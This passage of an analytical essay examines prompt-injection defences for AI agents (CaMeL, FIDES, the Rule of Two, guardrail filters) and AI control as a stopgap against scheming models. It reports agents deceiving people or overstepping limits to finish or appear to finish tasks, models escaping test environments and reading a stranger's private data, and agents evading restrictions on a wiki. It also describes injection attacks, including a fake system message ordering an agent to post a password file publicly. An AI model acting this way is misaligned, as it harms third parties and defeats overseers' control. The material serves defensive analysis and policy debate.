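Agents using CaMeL also completed substantially fewer of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks. The researchers found the same kind of loss on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks such as listing the sensors on a cooling unit that could reveal an overheating compressor. They excluded 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written and used the remaining 112. With CaMeL in each agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Protecting the messages between agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less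 than one point for the strongest two.

Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can run another search if a result shows that it needs one, but under CaMeL it can do so only if the plan already allowed for that search. In other cases, a specialist had no data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the rest of the plan used the wrong data. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so somebody has to document it for every tool.

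CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than filters and other light defences, partly because the model has to write a program instead of just choosing a tool. Plans become much longer when an agent operates a computer through its screen, since they must allow for whatever might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports averages of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan for such tasks, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

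Other designs may avoid some of these drawbacks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that lets an agent decide each step as it goes but restricts where data can flow. TACIT completed a share of AgentDojo tasks comparable to CaMeL's and stopped every attack but one. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another, and the policy allowed the quote.

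*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures the burden of security limits on agents by how often a person has to step in. Tasks where the next decision depends on untrusted text were especially hard to complete securely, but better planning greatly reduced the interruptions.

### Six patterns and two simpler rules

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for designing agents, including the one CaMeL uses:

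| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its actions before reading any untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
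| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text | Tamper with the text that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content of an action |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the search for information, but not how the model words the answer |

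They recommend map-reduce for tasks such as screening CVs. In the NCSC's recruiter example, a separate model without tools could read each CV and return only a score. An applicant could still inflate their own score with a hidden instruction, but could not lower anyone else's or make the system send an email.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because users rarely want a stranger's email to determine what the assistant does next. They based this judgement on case studies and did not measure the effect. Peters-Gill and colleagues later measured substantial losses in usefulness, both on industrial tasks and on AgentDojo, whose tasks include handling email.

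Another option is to make the user confirm every action. A careful user would notice a wrong recipient, but might miss stolen data encoded in characters that don't appear on the screen. Checking a message is also harder by voice than on a computer.

David C of the NCSC recommends a simpler rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the user's inbox or send mail in the user's name, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. However, the rule prevents much of what people want an email assistant to do.

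The Agents Rule of Two, which Glama (2025) reproduces, is less strict. It lets an agent have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent. An email assistant usually has all three, but its owner could limit it to drafting replies that the user sends.

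### Limits in real products

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows, which run agents on software projects, to treat agents as untrusted by default. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that each workflow has explicit limits on its permissions, outputs and network access. The agent can read but not make changes. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a separate job then checks the agent's output for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before the system applies any of it. This filter is a second layer of security, and the limits still apply if it misses something.

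Project owners can also choose whose text an agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests that an agent that reviews code should see only material that has been reviewed and merged into the project. An agent that sorts bug reports needs a looser setting because it has to read what the public writes. Integrity filtering is similar to the privilege-drop rule, except that the agent keeps its privileges and loses access to the untrusted text.

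These limits protect a project only if its owner sets them tightly. In July 2026 the company Noma Security disclosed an attack it called GitLost. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's guide, explains that a public bug report could manipulate a workflow able to access private projects and post public comments. That workflow had all three properties in the Rule of Two.

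Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, a different kind of limit released in May 2026. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. In the article's example, an agent sorts public bug reports, and one report contains a fake system message with instructions to read a file of passwords and post them in a public comment.

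Even if the message fools the model, FIDES limits the damage. The agent may read the file, but the session then contains private data, so the software blocks the public comment or asks a person to approve it. If the message had told the agent to overwrite a file, the software would have blocked that too, because the session contained untrusted text.

FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. If they forget to label a source, the software treats its content as trusted and public. With Google's safe types for web pages, by contrast, a program doesn't compile if the programmer forgets to make the text safe. Microsoft says it is considering a stricter default for FIDES and has asked developers whether they would accept one. The labeling can also be too strict, because one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer removes it.

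Google built a separate model for Chrome, called the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each action the agent proposes fits the user's goal. The design draws partly on CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the Critic receives only a description of the action, so an attacker can't easily manipulate it through a web page's text. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. But the Critic relies on a language model's judgement, so it can't offer the same guarantee as a fixed plan. Google uses it alongside spotlighting and training.

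OpenAI's approach is the bluntest. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting in February for organisations with high security needs, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode turns off agents, in-depth research, file downloads and live connections to other services. It also limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so that an attacker can't extract data through a request to an outside website.

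A stored page can still contain an injected instruction, and OpenAI warns that some ways of stealing data may remain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Because Lockdown Mode removes most of the features that make ChatGPT an agent, OpenAI says most people don't need it.

### The market for filters

Companies that sell older kinds of filters have been buying the makers of AI guardrails. Agent Security Index, a directory of security products for agents, lists Lakera Guard under its new name, Check Point AI Guardrails. Check Point made the 1994 firewall that let administrators use a mouse. F5 now owns CalypsoAI's guardrails, according to the directory's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, and Cloudflare sells its prompt-injection filter as part of its web application firewall.

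Vissers's *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* identifies the guardrail maker Protect AI as part of Palo Alto Networks, another firewall company. Not all the buyers make firewalls. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports that Anaconda, which sells tools for developing AI, bought Enkrypt AI.

Investors are also funding new companies that secure AI agents. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes a firewall that checks add-ons for agents. A month later, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on another start-up.

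These deals show that buyers and investors expect demand, but not only for filters. In November 2026, Agent Security Index listed 102 products, 28 of them from companies that had been acquired or had a parent company. Only 17 were prompt-injection firewalls or guardrails. Another 16 managed agents' identities and permissions, and others tested agents or recorded what they did. A product called a firewall may also do more than filter instructions. AIR Security's, for example, looks for excessive permissions as well as malicious instructions.

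Some companies in this market warn against relying on filters. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) says guardrails alone create "a false sense of security", and recommends narrower permissions and human oversight. It then promotes the company's own platform, so the warning is partly a pitch for a larger purchase. Vissers also sells an alternative, which monitors agents for unusual behaviour, but he gives a useful example.

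In the example, an assistant sorted email by rules such as "send invoices to Finance". An attacker added a comment to an email, assigning it the tags "trusted seller" and "invoice". The comment didn't look like an attack, so a text filter would let it through, but it changed where the assistant sent the email. A fixed plan would not have prevented this either, because the assistant's job was to sort emails by their content. The plan could only have limited the damage to a misdirected email.

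Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) calls guardrails the most common protection against prompt injection and compares them to web application firewalls, which it describes as a safety net for programs that nobody can properly secure. It adds that developers tend to use a smaller model as the filter because a filter has to be quick, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that only the larger model behind the filter can solve. An equally capable filter would make every request slower and more expensive.

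### What official advice recommends

The payment card industry made web application firewalls effectively compulsory, but official advice on agents mostly recommends limiting their permissions. David C wants those limits to work without depending on a language model. He aligned his advice with ETSI TS 104 223, a European standard for securing AI systems.

CSO Online's *Security agencies draw red lines around agentic AI deployments* (2026) reports that CISA and agencies in other countries called for tighter permissions, stronger monitoring and more careful deployment of agents. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises giving agents as few permissions as possible and having a person approve high-impact actions such as sending external email or deleting data.

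This advice counts against the idea that authorities are already entrenching filters, but it isn't binding. A future standard, insurer or large customer could still require a filter, because an auditor can check for one more easily than for excessive permissions.

### Are the filters becoming fixed?

Companies keep adding and maintaining filters for agents, but the filters' makers rarely present them as temporary. The Rule of Two, by contrast, explicitly applies only "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". If that research succeeds, owners could relax the limits on their agents and rely on detection. The rule includes no standard for how reliable detection would have to be.

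OpenAI was similarly vague about the "Elevated Risk" labels it introduced with Lockdown Mode. It will remove a label once it decides that better security has reduced the feature's risk enough, but it gave no measurement or test for this.

If an agent can plan a task before reading any untrusted text, its owner can use a better fix, such as the CaMeL design, and accept that the agent will complete fewer tasks. No comparable fix exists for tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads.

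Researchers are still trying to repair the model itself. Red Hat describes one technique, ASIDE, in which an application marks text as data and the model represents that text differently from instructions. This requires extra training and isn't yet a complete solution, but it suggests that the sale of filters hasn't stopped people from looking for one.

Filters stay in place mainly because they are easy to add and stop some crude attacks. They could become hard to remove as security companies build them into larger products and customers train staff to run them. So far there is little sign of the kind of dependence that keeps WordPress's backslashes in place.

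A filter can still make an owner less willing to limit an agent, as a calculation with mostly invented figures shows. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 requests a month. Limits like CaMeL's make it fail 134 more of them, based on the average loss for the two strongest models, and staff spend $5 on each failure, so the limits cost $670 a month. If 10 requests contain an attack and 2% of attacks succeed, there will be an average of 0.2 successful attacks a month. Assuming the limits would prevent all of them, they are worth buying if each successful attack would cost more than $3,350.

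The owner then adds a filter that stops half of those successful attacks. The limits now prevent only 0.1 attacks a month, so they are worth buying only if each attack would cost more than $6,700. An owner who expects to lose $5,000 per attack would have limited the agent before adding the filter, but no longer would. The filter has crowded out the limits. As in the earlier cost example, this is sensible only while the filter keeps working that well.

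There is no direct evidence that real owners have made this choice. Market growth can't settle the question, because some customers may be buying filters for agents they would otherwise have run with no protection.

The published designs suggest that filters and structural limits can develop together. GitHub and Google use both, and Microsoft, which sells a prompt-injection filter, also says security "can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations". But these companies have large security teams and may not be typical. Microsoft says in its post about FIDES that most agents in use rely on either a defensive instruction to the model or a homemade list of permitted items. The owners of those agents may never have considered anything like CaMeL, in which case filters did not displace it.

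An agent's owner can usually switch off a filter, but often has to rely on the seller for information about how well it works. Independent measurements would help, but in November 2026 Agent Security Index still marked its laboratory results as "pending" for guardrails from Akamai, Amazon, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Check Point.

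## 2023 to 2026: AI control as a measure meant to buy time

AI control aims to prevent unacceptable harm even if the model itself is working against its developers. This is a worse threat than the one that designs such as CaMeL address, which is that an outsider may fool the model. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* set out the strategy in early 2024, shortly after the non-profit's first technical paper on the subject.

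Redwood Research's main worry is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and undermines safety measures to gain power later. Alignment would ensure that a model doesn't scheme, and control would ensure that it can't get past the safeguards if it does. Redwood compares control to the way careful companies treat their staff. These companies can't be sure that no employee is secretly working for an attacker, so they try to keep their systems secure even if one is.

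If a developer has both protections, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both fail. Redwood also considers control much easier to test. A test of control measures what a model can do, but no existing test can reliably distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well to look aligned. Redwood therefore thought that developers could start work on control without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, and that it deserved at least about as much investment as alignment.

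### A stopgap with a stated limit

Redwood recommended control for early "transformatively useful" systems, meaning AIs that could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, perhaps by greatly speeding up safety research. Control would let developers use these systems before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy, possibly to work out how to align their successors.

AI control "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". It relies on people, and on weaker models that developers trust more, to check what the strongest model does. If the strongest model becomes much more capable than its checkers, the safeguards will stop working or become too inefficient to be practical, and developers will no longer be able to test them reliably. Redwood expected that developers would then need something that scales better, most obviously alignment. Control is unusual among the stopgaps in this history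 because its main proponents said from the start that it was limited and explained what would make it fail.

If tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood thought the true figure was probably 5 to 20%, because the testers might have missed something. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer also thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming. The overall risk is then below 0.1% based on the tests alone, and 0.5 to 2% after Redwood's correction.

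### Leike's case for solving alignment instead

In early 2025, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* that control should not replace alignment. He distinguished two uses of control. A developer might use it to run a model that isn't aligned well enough to trust, or to add a layer of protection in case a model is less aligned than it seems.

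Leike supported control as an extra layer of defence in depth because monitoring a model is cheap and has almost no downside. He was much more doubtful about using control to justify running an untrusted model. Developers don't know how to be sure that their testers have found the best strategies a model could use or brought out everything it can do, so they can't tell how much safety the control measures add. The same problem arose when researchers tested defences against prompt injection only against old attacks.

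He also doubted that control would keep working for superhuman models and thought it added little at the time because models did not yet pose much risk from misalignment. His advice was "Don't try to imprison a monster, build something that you can actually trust!"

A reader replied that control was "a temporary patch", but that companies would probably keep racing to build stronger AI whether or not anybody had solved alignment. Developers would then need help from early AIs that were not perfectly aligned, and control seemed one of the most practical ways to get it. Leike and the reader therefore disagree partly about whether developers can wait for alignment to be solved. If they can, Leike's preference for solving it first is hard to argue against. Otherwise, both have reasons to want control, though Leike would trust it less.

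### Wentworth's objection and Shlegeris's reply

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in early 2025 that control is aimed at the wrong risk. In his view, most of the danger comes from superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which people will build after the early systems that control is meant for. He sees the early systems as important mainly because developers hope to use them to work out how to align later ones.

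In the path to disaster that Wentworth thought most likely, a company asks an early AI system to work out how to align a superintelligence. The system produces research that looks good but is wrong, because people can't easily check such research and training rewards whatever persuades them. The company believes it has solved the problem, builds the superintelligence, and discovers the mistake too late. Because none of this requires the system to scheme, safeguards against deliberate sabotage would not prevent it. Wentworth thought 2 to 20% was a sensible estimate of the chance that an early system would scheme successfully, but believed most of the total risk lay elsewhere.

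Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, accepted this as a reasonable description of control's limits, but he was not convinced that control should therefore receive less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly worth a substantial share. He also said that control was never meant to be a complete plan. He considered getting useful research out of a scheming model part of the subject, but said researchers had mostly studied preventing disasters because that was simpler.

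About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified where they disagreed but had not argued it through. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

*Progress Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, summarises a study of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

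This looks closer to Wentworth's view than Redwood's, since agents that fake success on a task may also produce research that only looks right. It doesn't settle the argument, because a capable schemer would try not to leave such evidence. Safeguards built for schemers can also catch an agent that merely cuts corners, so control may be useful for reasons its founders did not emphasise.

### Would control hide the problem?

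Seth Herd, who also writes about alignment, doesn't oppose control but worries that if safeguards prevent the minor disasters early systems would otherwise cause, people may never become alarmed enough to solve alignment. A later model that the safeguards cannot hold could then take over. Herd called control a stopgap that might provide time to solve the real problem or might mask it, and he didn't predict which.

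Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, similarly fears that control would leave the world with fewer warning signs. He does not think control's main effect is to divert resources from alignment. If he is right, counting researchers and grants would miss the most important kind of crowding out.

One reply, in Redwood's post, is that catching a model in the act counts as a success for control, because clear evidence of serious misalignment would make a company much more likely to shut the model down until somebody finds a credible solution. A safeguard that works this way produces warnings instead of suppressing them. When somebody put this to Herd, he called it a good point but noted that a company might keep using a model it had caught.

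Chrome's XSS Auditor gives some reason to share his doubt, because its reports of blocked attacks made it harder to persuade developers that a bug needed fixing. People can take the same alert as evidence of a flaw or as a sign that the protection works.

A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose an early system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is within Wentworth's range for successful scheming. Suppose later systems then have a 50% chance of causing one, which is invented. The chance of getting through both periods is 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%. The other rows show what control or alignment research might change:

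| Case | Early risk | Later risk | Chance of avoiding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| Control halves the early risk | 5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Alignment research lowers the later risk | 10% | 45% | 49.5% |
| Control halves the early risk but makes people complacent | 5% | 53% | 44.7% |
| Control halves the early risk and makes early AIs useful for alignment research | 5% | 45% | 52.3% |

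With these figures, control does net harm if complacency raises the later risk by about three percentage points, and does the most good if it also helps researchers solve alignment. Nobody can measure changes that small in a risk of this kind, which may be why thoughtful people still disagree about whether control helps or harms overall. The table also shows that the disagreement between Wentworth and Shlegeris depends on how much effort it takes to halve the early risk, compared with cutting the later risk by five points. Wentworth's priorities are right if the two take about the same effort, but if halving the early risk takes far less, the case for control is strong even though the early risk is smaller.

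### What companies did after their models got out

In 2026 several models got out of their test environments, and their developers had to decide what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released models.

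*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, so it could not complete the task. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the testing software kept the session going. The model then found a third party's machine, took it to be part of the exercise, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model used up its allowance of text.

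Redwood argues for two protections because both must fail before a disaster can happen. In these cases containment failed, and the model's judgement did not make up for it. The two failures also had a common cause. The misconfiguration connected Claude to real machines and made its instructions false, so Claude had a reason to treat those machines as part of the simulation. If two protections each fail independently once in a hundred tests, they will fail together once in 10,000. If one mistake can defeat both, they may fail together almost as often as either fails alone.

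A company that blamed only the misconfiguration would repair the barrier and leave the model unchanged, which is how a stopgap takes the place of a fix. Anthropic came close to this position in a letter to Congress, which presented the incidents as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later walked the letter back.

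Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That diagnosis gives Anthropic a reason to change the model as well as the test environment.

An unreleased OpenAI model also escaped its isolated test environment in July, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI groups its response into more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alignment research.

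Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to improve safety. The failure of a safeguard therefore prompted more work on alignment as well as better safeguards. This counts somewhat against the fear that companies will fix the safeguard and do nothing more. But these incidents were public and embarrassing, whereas Herd and Kulveit worry about what happens when safeguards succeed and there is no scandal.

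The companies also did not catch everything promptly. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its staff found the relevant transcripts in August, while gathering material to share with METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

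In September outside researchers reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, where the agents had shared answers and tried to get around restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster, "You can't disclose what you can't see." Control can produce the useful warnings Redwood hopes for only if somebody notices them.

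### Why the risk was still low

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's guide to the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

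Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several claims. Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. If a model is misaligned only in certain contexts, or in ways Anthropic already knows about, safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases considered. They are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, which is the case control mainly exists for.

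METR staff reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

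That judgement matters for both sides of the argument about control. If a model would be safe even without safeguards, a year without catastrophe doesn't show that either the safeguards or alignment training works. The machines inside AT&T's gateway had similarly gone untested because attackers could not reach them. Limited capability is also the one protection that developers are deliberately removing, as they build more capable models.

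METR's wider study came to a similar conclusion about all four companies. Their internal agents plausibly had the means and motive to start small operations without human knowledge. The agents could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months. It found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

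Even simple safeguards can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. According to the security blogger's guide, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosing it led to a worse risk rating after the fact. The classifier guarded against misuse by people, not against a scheming model, but both kinds of safeguard need someone to check that they still work.

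### Are safeguards displacing alignment work?

OpenAI's decision to hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model is some of the best evidence that control is not simply replacing alignment. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. By then the company had already strengthened its monitoring and containment. If it regarded those safeguards as a replacement for alignment, it could have released the model.

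One decision is weak evidence, though. It concerned release to the public, where a developer has less control over how people use a model than it has inside the company. It also shows only that OpenAI required a certain result in alignment tests, and a company could require that while cutting the research that would make the tests trustworthy.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, presents alignment tests, containment and monitoring as defence in depth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the three stages. During research, models train without live internet access. Before employees can use a model elsewhere, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, reviews alerts from internal use, and has outsiders run tests. The model and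 its safeguards must pass a review at each stage.

EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because its monitors had caught a research model using a faulty setting to get partial access to the internet. The company acknowledges that stronger requirements for evidence slow its releases. So its safeguards have sometimes stopped work as well as allowed it to continue. Unlike the many web application firewalls that let traffic through when they fail, OpenAI's central system for halting models also stops their output if the system itself becomes unavailable, so a failure interrupts work instead of leaving the models unsupervised.

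Safeguards also use resources that a company could use elsewhere. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs during development. If the company had a fixed computing budget, monitoring would take a sixth of it (20 units out of 120). But we can't tell how OpenAI would otherwise have used that computing power. If it would have gone to building more capable models, the monitoring displaced no alignment research.

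Nobody seems to have published figures on funding, hiring or papers that would answer the question more directly. They would be hard to compile because the two fields overlap. Redwood notes that much research officially about alignment is also relevant to control. For example, a researcher who studies how to supervise a model stronger than its supervisor could be counted in either field.

Growth in control research would not settle the matter anyway, since some of the people doing it might otherwise have worked on ordinary security or on making models more capable. A better test would trace what individual researchers worked on, and what individual grants funded, before they moved to control. It would also help to have a record of a developer turning down alignment work because it considered its safeguards good enough, but none seems to be public.

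### Where the comparison with web security breaks down

Many programmers kept escaping input after parameterised queries were available. Alignment has no comparable fix. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Since alignment, like prompt injection, has no finished remedy, control can't delay the adoption of one. It could only slow the search for one, and that would be harder to observe than a programmer's choice between two known methods.

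Like control, current alignment training could be a stopgap that crowds out a lasting solution. If it makes today's models pleasant and cooperative without making later ones safe, it may reduce the alarm that would otherwise drive research. Herd conceded this when somebody raised it, though he thought such work was probably also making progress on the real problem. Cotra adds that outsiders can't easily tell whether good scores on companies' alignment benchmarks reflect real progress or training that taught models to game them.

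A web application firewall protects a passive program from outside attackers. In AI control, the system that developers protect and use may itself be the adversary, so even Bellovin's condition that the insiders behind a firewall be trustworthy is not met. This makes it harder to measure how well a safeguard works, because a capable model, unlike an SQL injection, might behave differently when a tester is watching. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report, acknowledging that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

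Ownership is simpler in AI control than it was for most websites. A developer trains the model, runs the safeguards and employs the alignment researchers, so it can replace its own safeguards without asking outsiders to rewrite their code. It is more like Google, which ran its own internal network, than WordPress, which has thousands of outside plugins. But a catastrophe would also harm people outside the company, who have no say in how much it spends on prevention. In the earlier cost example, an owner who bore only half the losses kept the stopgap even though the fix would have cost everyone less in total.

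Competition makes this worse. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back on its own can fall behind its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December.

Control also gets weaker as developers make their models more capable, because the model is itself the possible adversary. Attackers learn to evade web filters too, but a company doesn't normally strengthen them by improving its website. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "methods that scale" among the company's principles, but by Redwood's own account, control does not scale in the long run.

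An old packet filter can sit in front of a network for thirty years and still block some of the traffic it was meant to block. AI control is unlikely to remain effective that long against ever stronger models. The greater danger is that a developer will rely on it for one generation of models too many, perhaps by only a few months. A product schedule would be enough to entrench control for that long, even if no customers, auditors or trained staff depended on it.

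Nobody expected a web application firewall to help rewrite the program behind it, but Redwood hopes that controlled models will do some of the research needed to replace control. The comparison favours control in this respect, because a successful stopgap could bring the underlying fix closer. However, Wentworth's objection applies fully here. If people can't recognise good alignment research when a model produces it, the extra time may yield only a false solution, which would make the developer more confident about going ahead.

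### When does control end?

Daigle wanted every proposal for a temporary workaround to include an exit strategy, and control's proponents have partly met that standard. The conditions that Redwood and OpenAI have stated are of different kinds:

| Condition | What follows | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood: the strongest models become much more capable than the people and trusted models checking them | Developers need alignment or another approach that scales | How large a gap is too large |
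| OpenAI: a model and its safeguards pass a safety review | The model can move from research to employees, or from employees to the public | When a safeguard has become too weak to rely on for later models |
| OpenAI: structured safety documentation exists | A frontier reinforcement learning run can continue | How to make the documentation as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power |
| OpenAI's proposal for the industry: adequate safeguards at each agreed threshold | Developers can build more capable AI | Where the thresholds lie and how to pass the checks |

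Only Redwood specifies when control should be replaced by something else. OpenAI's conditions govern whether a model may advance. Its September document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. It describes the company as still working towards a full safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe.

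Developers need a condition for when to stop relying on their monitors to justify using a more capable model. They don't necessarily need a date for removing control. If somebody solved alignment, developers might sensibly keep the monitors as defence in depth, as Android kept its hardened memory allocator after adopting Rust. Redwood's condition could work if somebody could measure the gap, but Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

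Even when a condition is written down, people can disagree about whether it has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous risk report. A company that sets a threshold, judges whether its models have crossed it and can revise it has a lot of freedom to carry on.

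The third version of Anthropic's safety policy also dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if the company could not give enough assurance about risk, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His defence is understandable in a field this uncertain, but a developer that wants to stay flexible will find it hard to commit to an exit condition.

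Outsiders are gaining more access to the evidence. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. For the November review, METR also had extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important to METR's findings. In the same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

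Courts may also set conditions. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which the state says AI agents escaped testing environments, and EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards. Depending on its wording, the order could make OpenAI prove that its containment works or require particular safeguards indefinitely, much as the payment card standard did with website filters.
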